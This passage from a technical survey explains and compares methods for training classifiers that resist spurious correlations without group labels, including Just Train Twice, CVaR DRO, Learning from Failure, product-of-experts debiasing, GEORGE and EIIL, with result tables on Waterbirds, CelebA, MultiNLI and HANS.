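The proof requires the share of bias-conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, so the error set would shrink again. They also draw fresh examples at every step, so the network can't memorise them. On a finite dataset such as Waterbirds, the first model can memorise the rare images, which also removes them from the error set.

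### Results on the four datasets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with ERM and group DRO, choosing the settings for each method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | JTT, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | JTT, average | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
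| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 88.9% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 percentage points on average and beat Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure on all four datasets. On average, it closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, with 95% on CivilComments, 81% on CelebA, 75% on Waterbirds and 48% on MultiNLI.

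JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points lower than ERM's. The largest drop was 7.6 points on CelebA, where group DRO lost 2.7. On Waterbirds, the drop comes from weighting each group by its share of the training set. JTT classified at least 86.7% of every group correctly, so its accuracy on the actual test images was at least that high, compared with about 86% for ERM.

The error sets help explain why the gains differ so much. The worst group is the one on which ERM had the lowest accuracy. In the next table, *recall* is the share of this group that is in the error set, and *precision* is the share of the error set that belongs to this group.

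| Dataset | $T$ | $\lambda$ | Recall | Precision | Worst group's share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

MultiNLI has the least selective error set and the smallest gain. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the worst group, are only 2.2 times as common among the mistakes as in the training data. Contradictions without a negation word come next, at 1.35 times, so the first model's mistakes are spread over most of the data.

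The error set's high recall on CivilComments has little to do with identities. All eight groups of toxic comments have enrichments of about 8.5, whichever identity they mention, and all eight non-toxic groups have enrichments below 0.1. The first model must have called nearly every comment non-toxic, so its error set is close to a list of the toxic comments. JTT then roughly upweights the rarer class, which a developer could do with the ordinary labels alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simple label balancing matches group DRO's worst-group accuracy on this dataset. Group DRO is also a weak upper bound here, because it had to train on four coarse groups instead of the 16 overlapping ones used for testing.

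CelebA lies in between. Blond men are 10.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, but blond women, for whom the correlation holds, are 5.4 times as common and make up about three quarters of the error set.

### Which mistakes does the second model need?

JTT's impure error sets worked better than a perfect list of bias-conflicting examples. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to repeat all the bias-conflicting examples and no others, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA. This was better than ERM but far below the 86.7% and 81.1% that JTT achieved.

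On CelebA, about 98% of the bias-conflicting examples are women without blond hair, whom ERM already classifies well, so upweighting them does little for blond men. In general, a model does not always do badly on the examples that go against a correlation. A list of its mistakes has the advantage of showing where it actually fails.

Another experiment supports the same point. Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water, about 136 images, from the Waterbirds error set. These images are bias-aligned, so they look like false alarms, yet worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% without them. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the balance of labels, since waterbirds are the rarer class. The removal may also have hurt accuracy by reversing the spurious correlation. With $\lambda$ still at 100, the new training set would have 6,916 landbirds on water but only 1,057 waterbirds on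 water, so 87% of the birds on water would be landbirds. A smaller $\lambda$ might have avoided this. Liu and colleagues warn, about a related set of removals, that they had tuned the weight for the full error set.

The Just Train Twice paper also tests whether the particular images in the error set matter or only the number from each group. When every image in the error set was swapped for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86%. This suggests that the second model needs the right mixture of groups, and that the images the first model gets wrong are no more informative than others from the same groups. The test provides little evidence about waterbirds on land, because the error set already contained 49 of the 56 and there were only seven others to swap in.

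Coarser swaps lowered worst-group accuracy more. Replacing the bias-aligned images in the set with random bias-aligned ones lowered it significantly. About 77% of all bias-aligned images are landbirds on land, so this swap would mostly add images from the group that least needs extra weight. Replacing the bias-conflicting images with random bias-conflicting ones had only a slight effect, although on average it would cut the number of waterbirds on land from 49 to about 27.

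Low precision therefore seems tolerable, as long as the extra images don't create a new imbalance. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method for finding the rare images in Waterbirds. The method flagged roughly twice as many images as there were bias-conflicting ones, and worst-group accuracy still rose from 57.3% to 80.8% after rebalancing. The paper's explanation is that a little extra weight does almost no harm on an image that the model already classifies correctly. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single training run on one dataset.

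### Why not keep updating the list of hard examples?

JTT chooses its hard examples once. An older approach chooses them again at every step, by minimising the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. This is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples on which the model currently does worst:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^n q_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\;\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}$$

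Because each weight $q_i$ is limited, the weighted loss is highest when the weight is spread evenly over the $\alpha n$ examples with the highest losses, rather than all placed on one. If $\alpha$ is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss on these examples is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Minimising it, a method called CVaR DRO, therefore limits the worst-group loss without group labels.

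Computing the losses of all $n$ examples before every step would be too slow for large datasets. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed that it is enough to find the worst examples within each small random batch. Their guarantees cover convex losses, which those of deep networks are not, but the method runs on any network. Liu and colleagues adapted it for their comparison:

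| Dataset | ERM, worst group | CVaR DRO, worst group | JTT, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% |

Just Train Twice tracked which examples CVaR DRO was upweighting to see why it gained so little. On Waterbirds, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the proportion of waterbirds on land in the highest-loss fraction fluctuated between 1% and 10%. That fraction sometimes included only 20% of all waterbirds on land, compared with nearly 90% for JTT's fixed set. On CelebA, the search chose $\alpha = 0.0085$, which matches the share of the smallest group, blond men. They made up a slightly larger proportion of the upweighted examples than of JTT's error set, but CVaR DRO upweighted so few examples that it reached only 13% of the group. In a batch of 128 photographs, that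 value of $\alpha$ amounts to about one image, so each step depended almost entirely on the photograph with the highest loss.

Such a photograph may simply be mislabelled. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the trouble with CVaR DRO and a related method to outliers. They took a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend and removed the roughly 1,000 of its 5,049 training records that ERM fitted worst. Both methods had been unstable and less accurate than ERM, but became stable and accurate on the cleaned data. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, while the other two methods got much worse.

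A second weakness is in the objective itself. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for any classifier whose predictions are not random, CVaR computed by counting mistakes equals the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. With an average error of 1% and $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is 5% whether the mistakes all fall on waterbirds on land or are spread evenly over the dataset. By this measure, no model can beat the one with the lowest average error, which is what ERM aims for. The smooth loss used in training can distinguish between models with the same number of mistakes, so the result does not make CVaR DRO pointless, but it suggests why the gains are small.

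JTT can upweight bad examples even though it fixes the list in advance. To simulate an attack on the training data, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added corrupted images to Waterbirds. Between 98% and 100% of these images ended up in the error set, a higher rate than for waterbirds on land. Across JTT and one other method, the extra weight raised the attacks' success rates by 15 to 97 percentage points.

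Liu and colleagues tested the effect of updating the error set during training. They trained a first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and collected its mistakes as usual. Then, while training the second model, they replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the second model's current mistakes. They retuned the settings for each value of $K$.

| Epochs between updates ($K$) | Worst-group accuracy | Change from standard JTT | Average accuracy |
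|---|---|---|---|
| No updates (standard JTT) | 86.7% | | 93.3% |
| 50 | 88.6% | +1.9 points | 93.1% |
| 30 | 86.8% | +0.1 points | 91.4% |
| 20 | 72.1% | −14.6 points | 86.3% |
| 10 | 77.1% | −9.6 points | 89.2% |

"Just Train Twice" concludes that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical, at least on Waterbirds. Its results support a weaker claim, that frequent updates are harmful. Updating every 30 epochs made no difference, and updating every 50 gave the best worst-group accuracy of all.

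Liu and colleagues leave the reason open. One plausible explanation is that the rare images drop out of the error set once the second model classifies them correctly, and so lose their extra weight. The background then regains its advantage until the model misclassifies those images again. This would produce swings like those in CVaR DRO, which revises its list at every step. With 30 or 50 epochs between updates, the second model may have had time to learn the bird well enough to keep using it after the weights changed.

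## Can the first model be made simple or biased on purpose?

JTT gets its first model by stopping an ordinary training run early, but the best stopping point differs greatly between datasets. The stopping point would matter less if the first model couldn't learn the core feature however long it trained. Researchers have tried to build such a model by shrinking the network, training it on little data, changing its loss or heavily penalising its parameters.

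### A network too small for the core feature

*A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (Dagaev, Roads and colleagues, 2021) starts from the view that a hard problem is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a very simple network that does well on one is probably using a spurious feature. The paper's first model has a single convolutional layer with four small filters, followed by a classification layer. With no nonlinear step between them, the network amounts to a linear classifier, like the one in Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments.

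The second model is a standard deep network. It trains on every image, with the loss on image $i$ multiplied by

$$w_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 98%, the image has a weight of 0.02. If it is 10%, the weight is 0.9, or 45 times as much. JTT has only two weights, so it treats a narrow mistake and a confident one alike.

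For their main test, Dagaev and colleagues took all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 and added an artificial spurious feature to 30% of the training images in each class. One version used a line of three pixels in the top left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The other used a faint noise pattern over the whole image. After ordinary training, the deep network did badly on test images that carried the other class's feature. When it was trained with image weights from the small network, its accuracy was about equally high whether a test image had its own class's feature, the other class's feature or neither.

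As a control, they repeated the experiment with a first model of the same size as the second, then measured how well the weights alone could tell marked images from unmarked ones. For the coloured line, accuracy was 91.5% with the small network's weights and 70.0% with the large network's. For the noise pattern, it was 90.4% and 70.0%. Answering "unmarked" every time would also score 70%, because 70% of the images are unmarked, so the large network's weights were almost useless for this purpose. Training with these weights also lowered accuracy on clean images, because they reduced the influence of useful images along with the marked ones.

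This test is easier than Waterbirds in one respect. No training image carries the wrong mark, so the method doesn't have to find bias-conflicting examples. It only has to give less weight to the marked images, which leaves thousands of unmarked ones to learn from. In Waterbirds, every image has a background, and giving less weight to the bias-aligned images leaves only 240 others to learn from.

Dagaev and colleagues also propose using the small network as an early warning of spurious features, which they infer when it performs almost as well as the deep network. On a version of Colored MNIST, a linear classifier reached 97.0% and a deep network 99.9%, but the deep network's accuracy fell to 38.4% on ordinary digits. However, a small gap between the two models can also mean that the task is easy. When both were trained on ordinary digits, the linear classifier still reached 90.8%, compared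 with 99.6% for the deep network.

### A loss that favours easy examples

Nam and colleagues kept the first model at full size and changed its loss. Their method, Learning from Failure or LfF, trains two networks of the same design side by side. The first one minimises the *generalised cross entropy*,

$$\text{GCE}(p) = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\text{CE}(p) = -\log p$. Nam and colleagues use $q = 0.7$. Differentiating with respect to the parameters $\theta$ shows what the change does:

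$$\frac{\partial\,\text{GCE}}{\partial\theta} = -p^{q-1}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta} = p^q\left(-\frac{1}{p}\frac{\partial p}{\partial\theta}\right) = p^q\,\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial\theta}$$

Each example's gradient is the same as under ordinary cross entropy, but multiplied by $p^q$. Under ordinary cross entropy, the gradient on the correct label's score has size $1-p$. This is 0.10 for an example with $p = 0.9$ and 0.99 for a confident mistake with $p = 0.01$, so the mistake counts about ten times as much. With $q = 0.7$, the sizes become 0.093 and 0.039, and the mistake counts less than half as much. Early in training, the confident mistakes are mostly bias-conflicting examples, so the first model learns little from them and keeps getting them wrong.

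The second network trains with ordinary cross entropy, but each example has a weight that compares the two networks' losses:

$$W = \frac{\text{CE}_1}{\text{CE}_1 + \text{CE}_2}$$

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the weight behaves:

| Example | Correct label's probability, first model | Correct label's probability, second model | $\text{CE}_1$ | $\text{CE}_2$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
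| Bias-aligned | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bias-conflicting, half learned | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Bias-conflicting, well learned | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Mislabelled, learned by neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

The half-learned bias-conflicting example has about 19 times the weight of the bias-aligned one. Its weight rises further as the second model learns it, whereas CVaR DRO drops an example once its loss is low. This may be why LfF can update its weights at every step without the swings that hurt CVaR DRO. A mislabelled example gets less weight than a bias-conflicting one, but still far more than a bias-aligned one.

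On Colored MNIST, Nam and colleagues measured accuracy on test images in which every combination of digit and colour was equally common:

| Bias-aligned share of training images | ERM | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 98% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 99% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

In the last row, only about 300 of the 60,000 training images are bias-conflicting. LfF beat group DRO throughout, even though group DRO had the colour labels.

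The gain depended entirely on the biased loss. When Nam and colleagues instead trained the first model with ordinary cross entropy, on data that was 99% bias-aligned, the second model's accuracy was 49.9%, no better than ERM's. A network trained that way eventually classifies nearly half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, so it no longer identifies them well. LfF's first model stayed close to random guessing on those images.

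LfF also improved accuracy on photographs. On CelebA, average accuracy over the four groups rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, compared with 85.4% for group DRO. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions. The training photographs showed each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and the test photographs showed it in other places. LfF raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. The training set was meant to exclude untypical places, so it should have contained few bias-conflicting images, and Nam and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra weight on relatively hard images. The loss amplifies whatever is easiest to learn, which would be a handicap in a task where the core feature was itself easy to learn, such as colour.

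### Weak first models for language

Researchers working on language developed similar methods at about the same time. Their usual test is HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs for models trained on MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, pairs whose sentences share many words tend to be entailments, so word overlap is a spurious feature. In HANS the overlap is always high, but only half of the pairs are entailments. For example, "The doctor advised the president" reuses every word of "The president advised the doctor" but doesn't follow from it. A model that relied only on overlap would score 50%.

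Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, look for hard examples by tracking the first model's predictions throughout training. They call an example *forgettable* if the model gets it right at one point and wrong later, or never gets it right. One of their first models is a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors in each sentence and so ignores word order. The second model, BERT, trains on all of MultiNLI and then on only the forgettable examples.

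In MultiNLI as a whole, words like "not" and "never" occur in 31.5% of contradictions and 10.4% of other pairs. Among the bag-of-words model's forgettable examples, the figures were 9.9% and 11.5%, so the correlation between negation and contradiction was gone. Continuing training on these examples raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while continuing on the same number of random examples gave only 63.6%. But the forgettable examples could not replace the full dataset. A BERT model trained on them alone scored 68.2% on MultiNLI, compared with 79.9% for one trained on as many random examples.

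Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, use BERT for both models but train the first on only 2,000 random examples, for three epochs. They had found that BERT picks up an easy feature very early. When they marked some sentences with a digit that usually gave away the label, BERT soon scored 100% on test pairs with the right digit and almost zero on pairs with the wrong one. Training repeatedly on a small sample also makes the first model confident in its predictions on the rest of the training set.

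Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, make the first model small instead. Their first model, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, while the second, BERT, has 110 million. TinyBERT scores 67% on MultiNLI when trained on the full dataset. They read 1,000 training pairs that it had misclassified with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted "contradiction" and the second sentence contained a negation. In another 43%, it had predicted "entailment" and the sentences shared at least five words. These two features accounted for most of TinyBERT's confident mistakes, although nobody had specified either feature in advance.

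### Training the second model on what the first leaves unexplained

Sanh and colleagues don't reweight the examples. They use a *product of experts*, in which the two models predict together during training. If $w$ and $m$ are the scores that the first and second model give to each label, the combined prediction is

$$\text{softmax}(w + m) \;\propto\; \text{softmax}(w)\odot\text{softmax}(m)$$

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so adding the two models' scores is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities for each label and rescaling. The loss depends on the combined prediction, but training changes only the second model. After training, the second model makes predictions without the first.

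The effect is easiest to see with two labels. On an example whose correct label is the positive one, the push on the second model's score is $1-\sigma(m+w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose that the second model is undecided, with $m = 0$:

- If the first model is confident and right ($w = 4$), the push is 0.02. The second model hardly learns from the example.
- If the first model is undecided ($w = 0$), the push is 0.50, the same as in ordinary training.
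- If the first model is confident and wrong ($w = -4$), the push is 0.98.

In the last case, the push continues after the second model gets the example right. At $m = 4$ it is still 0.50, compared with 0.02 in ordinary training, because the second model has to outweigh the first model's mistake. Relying on word overlap no longer helps the second model, since the first model's predictions already reflect it.

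Utama and colleagues also tried a product of experts and weights of $1-p$, which Dagaev and colleagues later used. The two methods worked about equally well on HANS, at 68.5% and 68.6%. Earlier versions, whose first model was designed by hand to use word overlap, had reached 67.9% and 69.2%. So the automatic first model did nearly as well as one built with knowledge of the bias.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, train a small and a large model together. The loss has one term for their combined prediction and another, with weight 0.2, for the small model alone. Either model could learn a simple pattern, but learning it in the small model lowers both terms. To keep the large model from also learning it, the method refits each model's final classifier to predict the label without the other model. If both models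 then used the same information, the combined prediction would count it twice, so training lowers the loss by removing the duplicate.

Here are the results on MultiNLI and HANS:

| Method | First model | MultiNLI, before and after | HANS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues | Bag of words | 84.4% → 83.1% | 62.9% → 70.5% |
| Utama and colleagues, product of experts | BERT, 2,000 examples | 84.5% → 80.7% | 61.5% → 68.5% |
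| Sanh and colleagues | TinyBERT | 84.5% → 81.4% | 62.4% → 68.8% |
| Clark and colleagues | Small word-based model, trained jointly | 84.3% → 83.3% | 61.0% → 64.4% |

All four methods improved average accuracy on HANS and lost some accuracy on MultiNLI. The HANS averages combine gains on one half of the dataset with losses on the other. Sanh and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the non-entailments from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered it on the entailments from 98.1% to 81.1%. Joint training gained the least on HANS, but it raised accuracy from 57.7% to 68.4% on questions about images, where the most common answer to each type of question differs between training and test.

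A first model that works for HANS can still miss other spurious features. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues saw no improvement on three other tests. One of these consists of MultiNLI pairs that a classifier can't solve from the second sentence alone. Accuracy on it rose, from 76.5% to 78.0%, only when they built a first model that used only the second sentence. Building that model required knowing about the bias, and these methods are supposed to work without such knowledge.

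### Amplifying the bias

If a biased first model is useful, a more biased one may be better. Li and colleagues test this idea with a method called BAM, for bias amplification. In the first stage, every training example has its own adjustable vector $b_i$, which is added to the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i) + \lambda b_i,\; y_i\big)$$

The vectors start at zero and are trained along with the network, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly they affect its output. The network soon fits an easy example using features it shares with many others, so $b_i$ stays small. If an example is hard, its loss remains high and $b_i$ keeps growing until it produces the correct answer, which lowers the loss without the network having learned the example. After this stage, Li and colleagues discard the vectors, collect the examples the network gets wrong and upweight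 them as JTT does. They report that the vectors had clearly different sizes in majority and minority groups.

BAM had higher worst-group accuracy than JTT on all four standard datasets. But it also continues training the first model instead of training a new one, so the improvement can't be attributed to amplification alone.

Li and colleagues also propose stopping the second model's training at the point where the difference in accuracy between the classes is smallest, which doesn't require group labels. If all groups have similar accuracy, all classes must too, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, the group accuracies given earlier for Liu and colleagues' ordinary network on Waterbirds average 86.3% for landbirds and 84.5% for waterbirds if the two backgrounds are equally common. The classes differ by less than 2 points, but accuracy on the worst group is 72.6%. Nevertheless, the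 rule reduced worst-group accuracy little or not at all in Li and colleagues' experiments.

In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues amplify the bias by training the first model with a very strong penalty on large parameters, which forces it to find a simple rule. They then rank the images in each class by the probability the model gives to the correct label, lowest first. They score the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the bias-conflicting images come first and roughly the share of such images in the data if the order is random. Their dataset has photographs of six kinds of object in six contexts, with a 95% correlation between object and context.

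| First model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06 |
| Generalised cross entropy, as in LfF | 0.13 |
| ERM | 0.14 |
| Extra variables, as in BAM | 0.22 |
| ERM, training only the last layer | 0.25 |
| Strong penalty (FACTS) | 0.31 |

The loss that was decisive on Colored MNIST did not help here. One possible reason is that Yenamandra and colleagues start from a pretrained network, while Nam and colleagues trained their digit network from scratch. A pretrained network may fit objects and contexts almost equally fast, leaving little early bias for the loss to amplify. The comparison also favors FACTS over simpler methods, because it doesn't include a first model stopped early, as in JTT.

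Yenamandra and colleagues sort the images into clusters for a person to inspect, rather than training a second model. The clustering uses the biased model's outputs and a description of each image's content from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. To test the method, they took the cluster that best matched each combination of object and unusual context and looked at its top ten images. On average, 62% of these images showed the combination, compared with 27% for an earlier method called Domino. The two methods tied on Waterbirds (100%) and CelebA (90%).

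### How weak should the first model be?

The strength of the first model involves the same trade as JTT's stopping time. A weaker model flags more bias-aligned examples, and a stronger one misses more bias-conflicting ones. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues compared three first models of increasing strength on MultiNLI, with BERT as the second model each time:

| First model | Its accuracy | Training examples flagged | HANS afterwards | MultiNLI afterwards |
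|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 64.0% | 63,390 (16%) | 70.5% | 83.1% |
| BiLSTM, a small network that reads words in order | 69.6% | 46,740 (12%) | 70.4% | 82.9% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 17,748 (5%) | 68.9% | 83.0% |

The weakest model flagged more than three times as many examples as the strongest. Training on this larger set didn't hurt performance on MultiNLI and gave slightly better results on HANS. The set's size doesn't fully explain the advantage, because a random sample of the bag-of-words model's examples, the same size as BERT's set, still worked better than BERT's. This agrees with JTT's results on Waterbirds, where fewer than half of the flagged images were bias-conflicting. When the second model trains on a list of hard examples, a first model that is somewhat too weak appears safer than one that is too strong.

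In a product of experts, a first model that is too strong can do more damage, because the second model can learn to avoid the first one's predictions even when they are right. Sanh and colleagues replaced TinyBERT as the first model with larger networks. As the first model grew, the second model's accuracy on the non-entailments in HANS rose up to a point, while its accuracy on MultiNLI fell slowly and then steeply. With a first model of 41 million parameters, the second model scored 97% on the non-entailments but 3% on the entailments. It scored 28% on MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing among the three labels.

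Clark and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained a small model separately, froze it and combined it with a large one. The large model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance, and they suspect that the small model had learned much more than the bias. So they trained the two together instead. Sanh and colleagues' results with TinyBERT suggest that a frozen first model can also work if it is weak enough.

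Some methods choose the strength without group labels. Utama and colleagues look for a first model that gets 60–70% of unseen training examples right and makes more than 90% of its predictions with high confidence. Yenamandra and colleagues choose the penalty that makes the correct label's probability vary most within each class, because it should vary widely when the model is sure about the bias-aligned images and wrong about the others. This variation barely changed for penalties up to 0.1, doubled at 1.0 and dropped back at 2.0, where the model was presumably too restricted to learn even the context well. The ranking of bias-conflicting images was also best at 1.0, the value JTT uses on Waterbirds.

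Any such rule has to adapt to the task. Dagaev and colleagues used the same tiny network for all 45 pairs of classes, and it helped least on the pairs easiest to tell apart. Their explanation is that for a pair like frogs and ships, even this network can learn something about the objects themselves, so it downweights useful images as well as marked ones.

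## Can hidden groups be found without relying on mistakes?

JTT's error set records only whether the first model classified each training example correctly. It can't separate a bias towards the background from a bias towards the more common class. This is why the error set for Waterbirds missed most of the landbirds on water and included many waterbirds on water. The error set also depends on stopping the first model before it fits every image.

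Other methods use the first model's internal features, its outputs before they become a yes or no, its predictions on images it wasn't trained on, or its output on a blurred image to find groups.

### Clustering a trained network's features

A network's earlier layers turn each example into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the final layer predicts the class from these alone. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, argue that the features must therefore contain some information about any group on which the network does badly. If two kinds of waterbird had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the feature distributions differ, and a wider gap means that the two groups are easier to separate.

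Their method, GEORGE, works as follows:

1. Train a model by ERM to the end and record the features of every training example.
2. Compress the features to a few dimensions and cluster them separately within each class.
3. Choose the number of clusters by *silhouette score*, which is high when examples are close to their own cluster and far from the next one. Then split the clusters further to look for small ones, and discard splits that seem spurious.
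4. Train a second model with group DRO, treating the clusters as groups, and choose its stopping point by the accuracy on the worst cluster of the validation set.

Sohoni and colleagues added the extra splitting because standard clustering often missed small clusters, which tend to be the rare groups. No step, including validation, uses group labels.

On Waterbirds, one of GEORGE's clusters contained at least 93% of the landbirds on water, most of which JTT's error set leaves out. The cluster also contained many other images, and landbirds on water may have made up only a third of it. For waterbirds on land, GEORGE did no better than JTT. Its best cluster had a recall of at least 91% and a precision of at least 19%, while JTT's mistakes among the waterbirds had a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 26%.

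Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, but only from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. The features seem to have limited accuracy on CelebA. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a large image collection, the precision of the cluster for blond men rose from 14% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On their other datasets, the BiT features gave worse results than the ERM model's features. *SAGE* (2026) clusters features from another pretrained network, CLIP. Its clusters matched the true groups less closely on a dataset of cats and dogs in different settings, but worst-group accuracy still improved there.

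The clusters can also show a developer without group labels that a model does poorly on some subgroup, though they may understate how poorly. On Waterbirds, the ERM model's accuracy was 97.3% on average, 76.8% on the worst cluster, and 63.3% on the worst true group. In photographs of skin lesions, most runs also found a group that the original labels had not singled out, largely benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose, but training on the clusters did not improve results on that group.

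### Searching for the split that a biased model handles worst

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a definition of what a good feature should do. Suppose that the data comes in several *environments*, which are subsets where the spurious correlation has different strengths. A representation $\Phi(x)$ is *invariant* if it has the same relationship to the label in all of them:

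$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad\text{for every value } h$$

Suppose the Waterbirds images are split into two environments, one with the 4,555 images whose background matches the bird and the other with the remaining 240. Every bird over water is a waterbird in the first environment and none is in the second, so the background's relationship to the label is as far from invariant as it could be. A representation of the bird itself has the same relationship to the label in both environments.

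Invariant learning usually starts with known environments and looks for an invariant representation. The method of Creager and colleagues, EIIL, first does the reverse. It keeps the representation of a biased *reference model* fixed and looks for the environments in which that representation is least invariant:

1. Train the reference model by ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the following quantity as large as possible:

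$$\left\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1} \right\rVert$$

3. Train a new model with group DRO or an invariant learning method, using the environments from step 2.

In the formula, $\tilde\Phi(x_i)$ is the reference model's output and $w$ is a single number that multiplies it. If the model's confidence is right for an environment, a small change in $w$ barely changes the loss there. A confident model that used only the background would be wrong on all 240 mismatched images. Shrinking its outputs would quickly lower the loss on those images, so the gradient is large.

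According to Proposition 1 of the paper, if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the split that most violates invariance puts all examples where that feature agrees with the label (bias-aligned) in one environment and the rest (bias-conflicting) in the other. A reference model that also uses the core feature may still produce a useful split, but the guarantee no longer holds.

On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with the true groups. On the original Colored MNIST, an invariant learning method scored 68.4% with EIIL's environments and 65.5% with the dataset's own. The dataset's environments differ only in whether colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time, so they show that colour is unreliable less clearly than if matching and non-matching examples were fully separated.

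EIIL still depends on how biased its reference model is. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues got better environments from a partly trained reference model. On Colored MNIST, they varied the share of deliberately wrong labels, which determines whether colour or shape is the better predictor. With less than 10% wrong labels, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a handwritten rule based on colour, EIIL did well at every setting.

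The method can also end up relying on mistakes. A faster version of the search sorts examples by the reference model's confidence and separates the labels within each band. With a very confident model, this can separate the examples it got right from those it got wrong, as it did on CivilComments. Training with group DRO on these two sets raised worst-group accuracy there from 61.6% to 67.0%.

### Clustering outputs after one or two epochs

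SPARE, the method of Yang and colleagues, combines GEORGE's clustering with JTT's early timing. It looks directly for the early separation between groups that their theorems predict:

1. Train the network for one or two epochs.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters.
3. Train the second model on batches that sample example $i$ with probability

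$$p_i = \frac{|V_i|^{-\lambda}}{\sum_j |V_j|^{-\lambda}}$$

where $|V_i|$ is the size of the cluster that contains example $i$. The exponent $\lambda$, which is unrelated to JTT's, comes from the average silhouette score, so it needs no search.

If the clusters matched the four groups in Waterbirds exactly and $\lambda$ were 1, all four groups would appear equally often, and each waterbird on land would be about 19 times as likely to appear in a batch as each waterbird on water. After JTT's upweighting, by contrast, the groups' shares ranged from 13% to 48%. If $\lambda$ were 2, the smallest groups would appear most often.

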